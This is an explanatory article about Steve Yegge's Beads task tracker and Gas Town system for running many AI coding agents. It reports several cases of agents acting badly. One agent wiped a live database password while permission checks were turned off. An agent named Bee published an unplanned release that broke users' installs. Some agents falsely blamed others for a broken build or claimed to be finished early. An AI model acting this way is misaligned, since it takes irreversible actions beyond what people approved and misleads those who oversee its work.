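# Steve Yegge's Beads and Gas Town: tools for running many AI coding agents

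## Yegge's view that programmers will manage fleets of AI agents

Beads and Gas Town are two open-source programs for software developers who have AI write their code. The American engineer Steve Yegge released Beads in October 2025 and Gas Town in January 2026. Beads is an issue tracker, a database of tasks and the links between them, which AI agents use as memory that persists between runs. Gas Town starts many agents at once, assigns them work and combines their output. Yegge built both programs to act on his previously published view that programmers will soon stop writing code and instead manage fleets of agents that write it.

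Yegge came to this view late in a long career. He began programming at 17 and turned 57 in early 2026. According to his biographical page, *Steve Yegge*, he joined Amazon in 1998, moved to Google in 2005 and stayed there until 2017. During his Google years he built an internal index of the company's code and wrote a memo on software platforms that accidentally became public. In 2022 he became head of engineering at Sourcegraph, which makes code-search tools. He gave up that post in 2024 to write code again, and helped build the company's AI assistant, Cody. He left Sourcegraph in October 2025, the month Beads came out. That year he and Gene Kim also published *Vibe Coding*, a book named after a popular term for letting AI write the code. According to his own career history, he has advised companies on adopting AI since June 2026, for fees and equity. He therefore has a commercial interest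 in the future he forecasts, as he did at Sourcegraph.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it judges a task finished. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about these tools, describes it as a harness around the model, meaning ordinary software that supplies hidden prompts and tools the model can call. Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent Yegge first built Gas Town to run, works in a text terminal, outside any code editor.

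Yegge's March 2025 essay *Revenge of the junior developer* describes a typical job. The developer gives the agent the number of a bug report. The agent finds a way to fetch the report, sometimes by writing a throwaway program. It searches the code for the cause, proposes a fix, writes tests, and keeps changing the code until the tests pass. It asks for permission before using each tool, which Yegge called one of the biggest slowdowns in the process.

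Developers can turn those questions off, a setting they call "YOLO mode". The agent then works alone for long stretches, and nobody checks for harmful commands before they run. A few months after the essay, one of Yegge's agents wiped the password of a live database. In a post that Willison quoted in July 2025, Yegge called running without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" and said people should do it only if they accept that kind of risk. Most stages of his ladder of developer progress still assume that developers run agents this way.

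Providers measure and price the use of a model in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and the agent starts the next session with no record of the conversation unless something saved it. Yegge's favourite example is an agent that reports that someone else broke the build, when the same agent broke it one session earlier. Longer sessions are a poor solution. People at Anthropic told him that costs grow with the square of the amount of text in the window and that performance drops early, so developers have reason to keep sessions short and store the memory elsewhere.

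### From trust to a team of agents

Yegge explained his reasoning most fully in early 2026, in an interview with Kevin Ball on the podcast Software Engineering Daily. He said that someone who works with agents for hundreds or thousands of hours learns what they will finish and where they will go wrong. He uses "trust" to mean only this ability to predict. Once an agent has fixed a test properly five times, the developer gets bored and impatient watching it do so a sixth time. So the developer starts a second agent while the first one works, and then more.

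He told much the same story to the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. In O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, the bored developer soon has six agents running, and one of them has always finished and needs attention. Yegge thinks developers stop adding agents at that point. With better tools they can handle more agents, so they start more and are as busy as before.

By then the developer has the problems of someone running a team. Agents interfere with each other's work, one waits for another, and the developer forgets which of them is doing what. Yegge advises developers not to watch agents work and to look only at the ones that have stopped. The developer must keep in mind what the whole system does, much as a senior technical lead understands a product without having read every line of code. Yegge finds this hard himself, and told Ball that he sometimes has to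 ask an agent how a part of his own software works. Working this way also causes friction between colleagues. Two of Yegge's friends, each running about 20 agents, lost their temper with a third because his work relied on information that was two hours old, and they had made six decisions since.

Will Larson's *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) gives outside support for the last part of the argument, that coordination becomes the problem. In January his company, Imprint, set out to get every engineer using Claude Code daily. By April the engineers needed about ten separate workspaces each, because the usual way of keeping copies of the code had become a bottleneck. In June the whole company changed its task tracker because agent-driven work suffered without a shared, visible task list. The new list showed many trivial tickets that engineers could not keep up with by running agents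 on their own machines, and in July Imprint introduced an orchestrator, software that assigns work to several agents and monitors them. Imprint is only one company, but it met these problems in roughly the order Yegge describes.

The step from trusting agents to running more of them is weaker. Boredom explains why a developer starts a second agent, but not whether that agent's work is worth having. Yegge himself compares the experience to blackjack and slot machines, which also keep people busy. He also can't predict his agents' results very exactly. He told Ball that when he gives them hard problems, about eight in ten get done and two get lost, so he can predict the failure rate but not which jobs will fail. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a failure matters. Many employers need their software to work, but Yegge said that for most of his own projects the bar is very low and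 nothing has to work at all. He made an exception for Beads because other people depend on it.

### The eight stages

Yegge turned this progression into a ladder of eight stages, which he published with the launch of Gas Town. *AI Coding Maturity Levels*, a set of notes on his launch post, and other retellings describe a path from almost no AI to an orchestrator of one's own:

1. The developer uses almost no AI, perhaps code completions and an occasional question to a chatbot.
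2. A coding agent sits in a sidebar of the code editor and asks permission before it runs tools.
3. The developer turns the permission checks off, still inside the editor.
4. The agent grows to fill the screen, and the developer looks at code only as "diffs", displays of the lines that changed.
5. The developer leaves the editor for a single agent in the terminal, without permission checks.
6. The developer runs several agents in parallel, typically three to five.
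7. The developer runs ten or more agents and still manages them by hand.
8. The developer builds an orchestrator to manage the agents.

Yegge intended Gas Town for people at the last two stages. Ball, who was running three to five agents at the time of the interview, put himself between the sixth and seventh stages.

Yegge based the ladder, and his estimates of how many developers are at each level, on his own work and people he knows rather than on a survey. In *From IDEs to AI Agents with Steve Yegge* (2026), a March episode of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, he put 70% of engineers at the lower levels. In April, citing a friend who works at Google, he wrote that its engineers divide like those of most companies, with 20% using agents heavily, 20% refusing AI, and the rest using chat tools. In replies that Willison collected, Addy Osmani of Google said that more than 40,000 of its software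 engineers use agentic coding every week, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post completely false. Yegge then said that other Google employees had backed him anonymously. Osmani's figure is the only hard number in the exchange, but it does not settle whether Yegge was right, because an engineer who uses an agent once a week could be at almost any level above the first.

The ladder also measures two things. The first five stages differ in how closely the developer supervises a single agent and in which program, while the later stages differ in the number of agents. Yegge connects the two through his argument about trust, but a developer could run four agents and still read everything they write. Adi (2026), in *The 8 Stages of AI Coding*, treats the ladder as a measure of how many agents there are and how they are connected. He calls it the most useful map he has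 found and says he is deliberately skipping one stage.

Yegge often talks as if a higher stage were better. Commenters on Hacker News quoted him telling good engineers who carefully review an AI tool's code that they are going to get fired, and one commenter replied that he would rather have the careful engineer. But Yegge also gave Ball a counterexample. A friend of his, whom he ranks among the best engineers in the world, reviews everything the agents write and insists that the quality of his work is much higher than before. Yegge commented that quality is a choice and that he himself optimises for throughput. If so, the upper stages suit people who want a great deal of software and can accept that some of it will be wrong. Augment Code thinks teams with small, tidy codebases often get most of the benefit at the third stage, and that going further requires more checking and more tokens.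 The company sells a platform for running agents, so this advice could reduce its sales.

*We never needed software factories* (2026), a blog post from November, goes further and rejects the top of the ladder. It argues that factories make many copies of one thing, whereas copying software costs almost nothing, and that few developers yet get everything they could out of a single agent. If a codebase seems too large for one agent, the post attributes this to the large organisation that built it and recommends simplifying both. It proposes that people and agents work together on the same design at the same time. Yegge agrees that shared understanding is now the scarce resource, but his response is to run more agents and get better at keeping up with them.

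### The forecasts, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Yegge was still trying to persuade developers to use chat. He coined the term "chat-oriented programming" for a style in which a model types most of the code and the programmer steers it by refining prompts. Willison, in *The Death of the Junior Developer*, found the style surprisingly effective on small projects of his own. He also pointed out that Yegge was not an unbiased source, because he was working on Cody at the time.

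*Revenge of the junior developer* (March 2025) made chat the third of six waves of programming. It predicted that single coding agents would dominate the first half of 2025 and "clusters" of agents working in parallel the second half, with "fleets" arriving by early 2026 at the latest. In a fleet, unlike a cluster, supervisor agents keep the workers going and call in the human only when a worker is badly stuck. Yegge, who was running two agents at the time, expected each developer to run a hundred or more this way. He estimated that each wave from chat onwards would be about five times as productive as the one before. Over four waves, that would make a developer with a fleet about 625 times as productive as one who types code by hand, though Yegge did not state this figure and offered no measurements to support it.

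Yegge (2026), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, an essay from August, says that all this is exactly on schedule. That is true of his own work. Fleets existed by early 2026 partly because he had built a program to run them, and by August he was running 50 to 60 agents. Other developers have moved more slowly. The 2025 essay predicted that chat would be a last resort for many by that autumn, but early the next year he told Ball that most people still used it, and guessed that Claude Code had reached 20% of developers or fewer. In his career history, he writes of the months up to May 2026 that it is hard to sell people orchestrators when they are not even using agents. Van Eyck (2026), in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, found a similar gap in three new industry reports. At the frontier, agents now open more pull requests (proposed code changes) than humans do, while the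 median company pays twelve dollars for an AI seat. At the rate Yegge quoted in 2025, that buys about an hour of one agent's time. The 2025 essay said its dates might slip by six months, which is about how late Imprint was.

Two of its other predictions have been less accurate. Yegge expected development to move to the cloud almost overnight because he thought no desktop could run dozens of agents, but he now runs about 50 on a single powerful one. He also expected junior developers to benefit more than senior ones, since they adopt new tools faster. The web developer Chris Coyier, in a reply also titled *Revenge of the junior developer*, doubted this and thought a deep understanding of systems would remain valuable. Early in 2026 Yegge told Ball that senior people were benefiting more because they know what good work looks like. Willison similarly says that agents make software engineering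 harder and demand "extraordinary discipline and knowledge", in a passage that Fowler (2026) quotes and endorses in *Fragments*.

Yegge's boldest forecast in the August essay is that code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared code, will be "completely done and gone" by 2027, apart from a remnant that auditors require. Two years earlier he had written that everyone would need to get much more serious about testing and reviewing code. The engineer Dan Luu offers some support for Yegge's new view in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*. He has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no review produce much higher quality than any workflow that relies on review. But Luu learned testing during a decade at a company whose methods happen to suit AI, and at his present employer a human still reviews every fix from his automated pipeline. His experience makes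 it plausible that good testing can replace review, though it gives little reason to think most companies will have such testing within a year.

That same month, *Fences, not Sandboxes* (Yegge, 2026) argued that as agents grow more capable, people should govern them more by laws than by technical containment. Yegge admitted that agents still have poor judgement. He said the best model he uses makes decisions like a sixth grader, and that when he leaves it alone overnight, it makes at least one terrible decision.

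He also wants developers to take model welfare seriously, which means treating AI systems as beings whose interests might count. He expects the more humane developers to look back with shame on how they treated the models. He gives everyone else the practical reason that agents do better work when people treat them like people. The practical reason is easier to test, but it would give a developer no grounds for treating a model decently if the model worked better under abuse.

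In his latest forecast, Yegge argues that the field is heading for swarms of small models and away from ever-larger ones, according to the summary of Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026), an episode from 24 November. This fits poorly with his experience as he reported it in August. He had spent months trying and failing to get versions of Claude Opus to build a new client for his video game, and the stronger and far more expensive Claude Fable 5 then built it quickly. His own fleet at that time used Fable for design and planning and cheaper models for most of the implementation. For swarms of small models to take over, they would have to do the design work too, or hand it back to the human.

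## How Beads keeps track of work for coding agents

A coding agent starts each session with no record of the last one, so developers usually have it write its plan in a text file for the next session to read. Yegge worked this way for months before he made Beads, including on an orchestrator called vibecoder. That project had 605 obsolete plans when he scrapped it in its fifth week, according to the AI-written notes attached to his launch essay, *Introducing Beads* (2025), on his site. Agents are bad at keeping plan files current, so finished steps stay on the list and abandoned plans sit next to their replacements. The model also has to reread the files every session to work out how the tasks depend on each other.

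Yegge says he came up with Beads in about fifteen minutes of discussion with Claude, after deciding that all he wanted was a fancy to-do list in git. Git is the version-control system most programmers use to share their code and keep its history.

### A graph, a database and a history

Yegge told Software Engineering Daily that three ingredients make Beads useful. The first is a graph, in which each work item, or bead, has explicit links to other beads, so agents no longer have to infer the order of the work from prose. The second is a SQL database, which an agent can query for a short list of tasks that are free to start, without reading the whole plan. The third is Git, which keeps every earlier version of the plan and carries the plan between machines. Text files in Git lack links that a program can query, and an ordinary database doesn't keep the plan's history.

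Each bead has an ID, a title, a type such as bug or task, a priority from 0 (critical) to 4, and a status that moves from open to in progress to closed. It can also hold a specification, design notes and comments. Agents create and update most beads with a command called `bd`, and the human mainly checks on progress.

Beads launched with four types of link, which Gas City's *How Beads Works*, part of the current documentation, defines as follows:

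- **blocks**: one bead must close before the other can start.
- **parent-child**: one bead is part of a larger one. If something blocks the parent, it blocks the children too.
- **related**: the two beads have something to do with each other, with no effect on their order.
- **discovered-from**: an agent found this problem while working on that bead. This has no effect on order either.

Later versions added more kinds of links between tasks. Gas City's *Dependencies and Gates* lists one for work that should run only if another task fails, and one for work that waits until all of another task's children are done. Beads rejects any link that would create a cycle, because tasks that wait for each other would never start.

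Suppose a plan has four tasks. A, designing a database, blocks B and C, which build two features on it, and B and C both block D, a test of the two together. While an agent works on A, it notices an unrelated bug in the login page and files it as E, discovered from A. The command `bd ready` returns the beads that are open and have nothing open blocking them:

| Moment | In progress | Ready | Blocked |
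|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is complete | – | A | B, C, D |
| An agent claims A | A | – | B, C, D |
| The agent files E | A | E | B, C, D |
| A closes | – | B, C, E | D |
| B and C close | – | D, E | – |

A second agent can fix E while the first is still working on A. A new session that starts after A closes can run one command to see that it can take B, C or E. If it looks up E, it finds a link to A, the task during which the bug was found. Yegge says agents use these links heavily to reconstruct how a job unfolded. The links also give agents a way to record problems outside their current task, which they otherwise tend to ignore.

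The list of ready work is only as accurate as what earlier sessions wrote down. If E were a flaw in the database design that B relies on, the agent would have to add a blocking link as well, because a discovered-from link alone doesn't block B. And if a session crashes in the middle of A, a new session that asks only for ready work won't see A, since the list leaves out beads in progress.

Yegge also found that agents say they are done and stop before they have tidied up. To prevent this, he has them follow a checklist he calls "land the plane", in which they file beads for any remaining work, run the tests, synchronise the tracker and write a prompt for the next session. He says agents will work through it even when their context window is nearly full.

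Old beads would eventually take up space in the context window too, so a version from October 2025 could use a small Claude model to summarise beads that had been closed for 30 days. This shrank them by 70 to 80% and cost about a dollar per thousand beads.

### Commands built from wrong guesses

An agent can use a tool only if it knows the commands, and explaining them takes up context. When Yegge's agents guessed a `bd` command that didn't exist, he often added it. He says he "made their hallucinations real, over and over" until nearly every guess was correct, in a January post that Willison (2026) quotes. After four months, Beads had more than 100 subcommands, many with aliases and alternative spellings.

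He calls this "desire paths" design, after the tracks people wear into grass where nobody laid a path. A human would find the result bewildering, but the agent rarely has to look anything up. The drawback is a much larger program to maintain, fitted to the habits of the particular models whose guesses shaped it.

Beads has few everyday commands. `bd update --claim` assigns a bead to an agent and marks it in progress in one step, so two agents can't both take it. `bd remember` stores a fact about the project. At the start of a session, `bd prime` prints those facts along with instructions for using Beads.

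### From text file to Dolt

By Yegge's own account, he and Claude combined his choice, git, with Claude's choice, SQL, "in the worst possible way". Beads wrote each issue as one line of JSON, a structured text format, in a file that git tracked. Each machine also copied that file into a local SQLite database, which Beads used for queries. Beads wrote database changes back to the file after five seconds without another change. When git brought in a newer file, the next Beads command loaded it into the database.

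Beads had trouble keeping the two copies in sync almost immediately. Beads' *bd* (2025), the project's README as of 15 October, announced a fix for a bug in the automatic loading that had silently overwritten local changes. The fix used a check for beads that shared an ID but differed in content. A week later, the README opened with a warning that the 0.9 versions duplicated and lost data when a project had several streams of work. It told people to use Beads for one stream only, although the line "No more lost work, ever" still appeared further down the page.

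Issue IDs caused much of the trouble. Beads at first numbered issues in sequence, so two agents working on separate branches would both create a bd-10, for different tasks. Beads could renumber one of them and update every mention of it in other issues, but mentions elsewhere, such as in commit messages, kept the old number.

Version 0.20.1 replaced the numbers in bead IDs with short hashes, giving IDs such as bd-a1b2 that two agents are unlikely to produce independently. According to the README for that version, Beads generated the hashes from random data. The current documentation instead lists the bead's title, description, creator and creation time as the inputs.

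A four-character hash has 65,536 possible values. According to the README, the chance of at least one repeat reaches 50% at about 304 issues. The README calls its rule for lengthening the IDs conservative, but the rule adds a fifth character only at 500 issues, when the chance of a repeat is about 85%. Beads reduces the risk by giving a new bead a longer hash if it finds that the short one is taken. The remaining danger is that two agents choose the same hash before they synchronise. If each creates 20 beads in that time, the chance of a clash is about 0.6%, whereas with sequential numbers a clash was certain.

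Hashes didn't prevent conflicts when two agents edited the same bead. Git merges text line by line, and each bead was stored on a single line, so if one agent changed a bead's priority and another changed its status, git reported a conflict. VirtusLab, a software consultancy that reviewed the code, thought the format often resisted conflicts, but Yegge said early in 2026 that it had them all the time. Edits to different beads usually merge cleanly, but many agents working from one plan are much more likely than a single developer to make conflicting edits to the same bead.

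Beads then moved to Dolt, an SQL database with built-in history and git-style branches and merges. Yegge said he would have picked it at the start if he had looked, and that its founder, Tim Sehn, turned out to be an old friend from Amazon. Dolt merges field by field, so both edits in that example survive. It also removed the need for a second copy, so the JSON file is now only an export. Gas Town Hall's *bd*, a more recent README, warns that the export does not replace a backup.

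With Dolt, an agent can no longer close a bead and submit its code in the same commit, as it could when the plan was a file in git. A bead can now be closed while its code still awaits approval, which makes the next task look ready too early. Beads handles this with "gates", special beads that hold work back until a proposed change has been merged, the tests have passed, some time has gone by or a human has approved. Someone has to set up each gate and make sure the command that checks it gets run.

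In the default mode, only one process can write to the database at a time. Several agents can write at once only with a separate database server, which the original design was advertised as not needing.

### Whether an agent needs it

In their interview, Ball objected that telling an agent to track its thinking in SQLite gets "shockingly close" to Beads. Yegge agreed, but said Beads has links no human would have thought of, such as discovered-from, because Claude helped design it. That is a weak defence now that the idea is public, since anyone can add a column for it to their own database. IDs that stay unique when agents work in parallel and edits that merge are harder to copy, and Beads needed months of broken releases to get both working. A developer with one agent on one machine has little use for either, and a notes file may well be enough.

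People who run several agents have a better reason to use Beads. In *I Lost Track of What My Agents Were Doing*, Skulbru (2026) describes running parallel Claude Code sessions across a dozen code repositories, with long efforts that split into many proposed changes and stayed blocked for months. He found GitHub unsuitable for tracking unfinished work, and a knowledge base served a different purpose. He chose Beads and left Gas Town, which stores its agents' work in Beads, for later.

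Another objection is that AI wrote the code and people have read little of it. Yegge told Ball that the codebase was "garbage right now" and that he was a month behind on reviewing it, though it passed its tests and people were using it. He expected to clean it up within weeks. October's data-loss bugs had reached users, so passing tests was weak assurance for a program meant to store information reliably.

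Evidence that Beads makes agents better at their work is mostly testimony. A colleague told Yegge that it was a huge unlock and that he didn't understand why. On Hacker News, one user described an app for which AI had written every bead and every line of code. The user opens an agent and tells it to start working. Another reader asked for an example of something Claude could do with Beads that it otherwise couldn't. The app isn't such an example, because the same agent might have finished it using a text file. To find out whether Beads helps, someone would have to give the same agents the same long tasks with Beads and with plain notes, and compare how many they complete.

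Early in 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's to-do list with a feature called Tasks, which includes dependency tracking according to the release notes for version 2.1.16. Yegge says that the company credited Beads in a blog post and soon took the post down. *Task Management for Agentic Coding*, a developer's post from around the time Tasks appeared, supports the first claim by quoting Anthropic's statement that "we took inspiration from projects like Beads by Steve Yegge". That wording makes Beads one example among several. The claim that Anthropic removed the post rests on Yegge's word. Tasks weakens the case for installing Beads, because Claude Code users now get linked tasks without it.

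### Adoption and the unplanned release

Beads collected a thousand stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in its first six days. It has since reached 26,600 stars and 1,800 forks (copies that other developers make to modify), according to the project page of Gas Town Hall, the GitHub organisation that now hosts it. Stars indicate interest but are weak evidence of how much people use the software.

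The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), which rates software tools in a regular survey, listed Beads in April as something to assess. On 4 November it moved Beads up to "Trial" because many Thoughtworks developers now use it by default with coding agents. Their teams still plan in ordinary trackers such as Linear, and use Beads for the smaller tasks that agents create along the way.

Thoughtworks also finds that Beads, once a lightweight tracker, has become heavier. Installations running different versions can't share a database, so Thoughtworks advises each team to settle on one version. Gas City, the company that now maintains Beads, tells users upgrading to release 1.3.4 from version 1.2.2 or earlier to read the upgrade instructions first. It also tells many of them to run a command afterwards that recalculates which beads are blocked.

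A careless release of Beads can therefore stop many people's work at once. In August 2026 one of Yegge's own agents, a Claude Fable instance called Bee, published a new version that nobody had planned. Yegge wrote on 24 August that this had happened the week before and "broke everyone", but he didn't say which version it was or how many users it affected. He blamed the model's poor judgement. But Bee was able to publish because Yegge's setup let an agent release software to the public without a human's approval, even though Beads already had a gate for requiring that approval.

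## How Gas Town runs many coding agents at once

Beads can show an agent which task is free, but it doesn't start the agent, stop two agents from overwriting each other's files, or combine their work. Yegge built Gas Town to deal with the collisions, waiting, early stops and lost work of running many agents. He told Software Engineering Daily that Gas Town began when he gave each agent its own working copy of the code, a name and a mailbox.

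Steve Klabnik, a programmer known for his work on the Rust language, explained Gas Town in simple terms in *How to think about Gas Town*, written within two weeks of the launch. In his account, a workspace holds projects, each project has an ordinary bug tracker, and AI agents work through the bugs on their own. Klabnik thinks someone was bound to try this once agents could finish programming tasks, since people already organise work as lists. He also recognised ideas from Erlang, a programming language for systems that must keep running. In Erlang, supervisor processes restart failed ones, and processes send messages to each other's mailboxes.

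An odd vocabulary of mayors, polecats and convoys makes this simple design hard to see. Klabnik believes Yegge chose it deliberately. He thinks a well-known writer's experiments attract attention before they are ready, and that strangeness draws in people who share the writer's aims and puts off the rest. Klabnik was guessing, since he had neither asked Yegge nor tried the program. Yegge has said that he made the launch "smug" on purpose, with a cast of characters and a song, but he wanted to shift the whole industry's argument about AI rather than select his audience.

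The vocabulary also put off people who might have been interested. In *getting up to speed on gastown*, McCanna recalls dismissing the launch post in January because of its language and pictures. When he reread it in April, he had been building his own tools for coordinating agents and found that he had duplicated parts of Gas Town. That supports Klabnik's view that somebody would have built it anyway.

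### From a request to merged code

Suppose a developer wants to let customers reset a forgotten password. The developer tells the Mayor, the agent that coordinates the others and that humans normally talk to. The Mayor splits the request into beads, perhaps one for storing reset codes, one for the email and one for the web page. It groups them in a convoy, which tracks the whole request and can notify the developer when the last bead closes.

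The Mayor then assigns each bead to a polecat, a worker agent whose session ends when its task does. It places the bead on the polecat's hook, a stored record of the agent's assigned work. Each polecat works in its own git worktree, a separate working copy of the code repository, so two polecats can edit the same file at the same time. Any conflict between their edits comes up only when someone merges them into the shared version of the code.

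When a polecat finishes, it runs a command called `gt done`, which uploads its changes and files a request to merge them. The Refinery, an agent dedicated to merging, tests the changes, adds them to the shared version and closes the bead. The version 1.0.0 README (Gas Town, 2026) recommends a workflow in which the human reviews the work once everything in the convoy is done. By default, the code has already merged by then. Teams that want to approve changes before they merge can have the Refinery use GitHub pull requests instead.

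### How work survives a lost session

A polecat's session may crash halfway through the password page, or its context window may fill up. Gas Town treats both as routine. According to Gas Town Hall's *Polecat Lifecycle*, the polecat's name and worktree outlast the session. The worktree keeps every edit, including unfinished ones, and the hook still holds the assignment, so only the conversation is lost.

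The replacement session starts in the same worktree, loads the instructions for its role and checks its hook. It must then begin work at once. Gas Town Hall's *The Propulsion Principle* states the rule as "If you find something on your hook, YOU RUN IT". The rule prevents a restarted polecat from introducing itself and waiting for someone to confirm the job. The agent monitoring it would assume that work was under way, nobody would reply, and the job would stop.

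According to Gas Town's command reference, an agent that notices its context window filling can mail itself a handoff note, which the next session reads when it starts. A new session can also question an earlier one with the `gt seance` command.

Gas Town's *Polecat Lifecycle and Patrol Coordination* (2026) claims that a job will eventually finish if the assignment stays on the hook, the worktree survives and something keeps starting new sessions. That is too strong, because restarting an agent doesn't help if it can't do the task. The design therefore stops the restarts after three crashes on one step and notifies the Mayor. It also allows for agents sometimes repeating work, since an interrupted step starts again from the beginning. Repeating a file edit is usually harmless, but repeating a step that emails customers can send them duplicates.

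The steps come from workflow templates, which Gas Town calls formulas. It calls a running copy of a formula a molecule. In the README's example of a software release, an agent raises the version number, runs the tests, builds the program, labels the release and publishes it, in that order. The standard formula for polecats has ten steps, including a review of their own work.

At first Gas Town stored every step separately, so a new session could see which steps the last one had closed. This added more than 6,000 rows a day to the database. Since version 0.9.0, released on 1 March 2026, polecats by default get the steps as a checklist, and the database holds only the assignment. Gas Town's *Molecules* recommends turning step storage back on for releases and other long jobs. Without it, a restarted polecat still has its assignment, but has to work out from the files and any notes how far the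 last session got.

### Mailboxes and monitors

Agents coordinate by sending each other mail, which Gas Town stores so that messages survive a crash. Yegge credits the idea to another developer, Jeffrey Emanuel, and thinks it works because models were trained on so much email. In an early version, he named the polecats after Snow White's seven dwarfs, and he once found the Mayor telling the polecat Sneezy to read its own inbox and do its own work.

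Mail doesn't help when an agent has stopped reading it, so Gas Town has a chain of monitors. The first is the daemon, an ordinary background program that checks every three minutes whether the agents' sessions are still running. The daemon can't determine whether a silent agent is stuck or thinking. Gas Town Hall's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* explains that telling the difference takes a language model, but that keeping one running while the system is idle wastes tokens.

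The daemon therefore starts Boot, an agent that makes one decision, whether to wake the Deacon, and then exits. The Deacon is a long-running agent that patrols all the projects. It can't wake itself, because a hung agent can't detect that it has hung. The Deacon records the time at the start of each round, and Boot leaves it alone if the record is less than five minutes old and wakes it if the record is more than fifteen minutes old. The Deacon in turn checks on each project's Witness, which watches the project's polecats, prompts any that have stalled and restarts any that have crashed.

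The monitors have also caused problems themselves. The lifecycle document cites a bug it calls the "Deacon murder spree" as a reason for slow, cautious detection, and the daemon now waits for 30 minutes of silence before it treats a session as hung. Gas Town's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 0.11.0 removed a check that had been killing healthy Witnesses and Refineries. Later that month, version 0.13.0 removed a plugin that had repeatedly killed the sessions of long-lived agents. Several layers of monitoring protect against a crash in one of them, but each layer can also shut down an agent by mistake.

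Yegge doesn't expect the whole structure to last. When he showed Gas Town to people at Anthropic, they felt it was working around bugs in their model. He agrees that about half the roles exist only to tell other agents to do their jobs, and expects better models to need two or three levels at most.

### The Refinery's merge queue

Polecats that start together work from the same version of the code, and each merge changes the version that the remaining work has to fit. Yegge calls merging one of the new bottlenecks in software development, and says he created the Refinery because some changes have to be redone rather than combined. A fresh polecat redoes those changes on the current code.

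Testing each change separately is slow, so since version 0.9.0 the Refinery has tested them in batches. It stacks the waiting changes on top of one another and runs the tests once on the whole stack. If eight changes are waiting and all are sound, one run clears all of them. If the run fails, the Refinery splits the batch in half and tests again. Suppose only the seventh change is faulty:

| Run | Changes under test | Result | What follows |
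|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Fail | The batch contains a fault |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Pass | These four can merge, so the fault is in 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | Pass | These two can merge, so the fault is in 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 7 | Fail | Change 7 needs repair |
| 5 | 8 | Pass | Change 8 can merge |

Each run also includes the changes that earlier runs cleared. The Refinery needs five runs, instead of the eight it would need to test the changes one by one. If the tests take 20 minutes, that saves an hour. The saving depends on most changes being sound. If the third change were faulty too, the search would take eight or nine runs, and batching would save no time.

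The method also assumes that faults don't interact. Suppose changes 3 and 7 each pass alone but fail together. The search would identify 7 as the faulty change only because it came later in the queue, and a polecat sent to repair it might find nothing wrong. This is more likely when many agents work on one program without seeing each other's changes. Danjou sells a merge queue, but he concedes in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* that a batch sometimes fails even though each agent wrote something defensible.

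Even a perfect search keeps out only the faults that the tests can detect. Klabnik calls Gas Town "aggressively not rigorous" and wonders whether rigour has to mean more than passing tests when agents merge code by themselves. He is sceptical, but thinks it reasonable to relax rigour in an experiment.

### Why polecats know little and crew know a lot

Yegge says that people at Anthropic disagree about how much to put in a context window. Some keep it small, with one narrow task per session, because that is cheaper and the model performs better. Others fill it with background, because a model makes better strategic decisions when it is given the reasons for its work. Yegge told them that Gas Town has two kinds of worker, one for each approach.

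Polecats get short, narrow contexts. Someone has already done the difficult thinking and written it into the bead, so a polecat needs only its task, and little is lost by restarting it. Crew are long-lived agents with whom the human discusses design and hard problems. When Yegge reaches a difficult part of the code, he gives a crew member one document after another until it understands how that part fits into the whole. Restarting that agent would lose the background he had built up.

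The two kinds of worker also face different checks. According to Gas Town Hall's *Understanding Gas Town*, the Witness watches polecats and the Refinery merges their changes, while nothing monitors the crew, who add their changes directly to the shared code. The hardest work therefore gets the fewest automatic checks and relies on the human in the conversation to check it. This is reasonable for a developer who talks to one crew member at a time, but Yegge said early in 2026 that he gives every crew member a hard problem and moves on to the next.

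### From the first working run to version 1.0

Yegge wrote Gas Town with ordinary Claude Code sessions, and wanted it to eventually take over its own development. He and his friends compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code, becoming able to compile itself. Several times he thought it was ready, but it stalled. Then on 28 December 2025, while he was describing what to do next, the Mayor began reporting finished convoys and features that he hadn't worked on. He launched Gas Town four days later.

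The episode showed that the agents could carry a series of tasks through to the end without Yegge. The test was lenient because Yegge, the author, judged the results himself and wanted a first approximation quickly. He did not follow it with a harder one. In August 2026 he wrote that he had only used Gas Town to build itself (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Version 1.0.0 came out on 3 April 2026. According to its README, managing four to ten agents by hand is chaotic, while Gas Town scales "comfortably to 20-30 agents". This is a design claim that isn't backed by measurements. The README also describes a separate view that lists stuck agents, because they become difficult to spot in the activity log when 20 to 50 or more agents are running. Memory also limits the number of agents, since Yegge estimated that each running copy of Claude Code uses about a gigabyte.

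Gas Town 1.0 "marks production stability", according to its release notes. It came out only five days after version 0.13.0, whose many fixes included one for a bug that could start two Mayors at once. Version 1.0 did add some safeguards. Polecats now need the Mayor's approval before they expand a task, and they can't run commands with administrator rights. A plugin can also stop the system when a model provider starts refusing requests because there are too many.

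By then Gas Town could also run other companies' agents. According to its release notes, version 0.7.0 let users add an agent through its settings, and 1.0 came with ten presets, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and GitHub Copilot. A preset lets Gas Town start an agent and give it work, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the work well. Around the time of the launch, Yegge had said that only Claude Opus 4.5 was strong enough to run Gas Town reliably, and that even with that model Gas Town broke a lot.

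On 4 March 2026 Yegge announced his next project, the Wasteland, a network that links separate Gas Town installations. Anyone can post a task on its shared "wanted board". Another installation claims the task, does the work and submits evidence, such as a link to the finished change. A validator then issues a "stamp", which rates the work on several measures, including quality. According to *Wasteland*, documentation from Kilo, a company that offers Gas Town as a hosted service, participants copy a shared Dolt database, record their claims and evidence in the copy, and propose merging their changes into the original. Teams can run their own Wastelands, and workers keep their reputation when they move between them.

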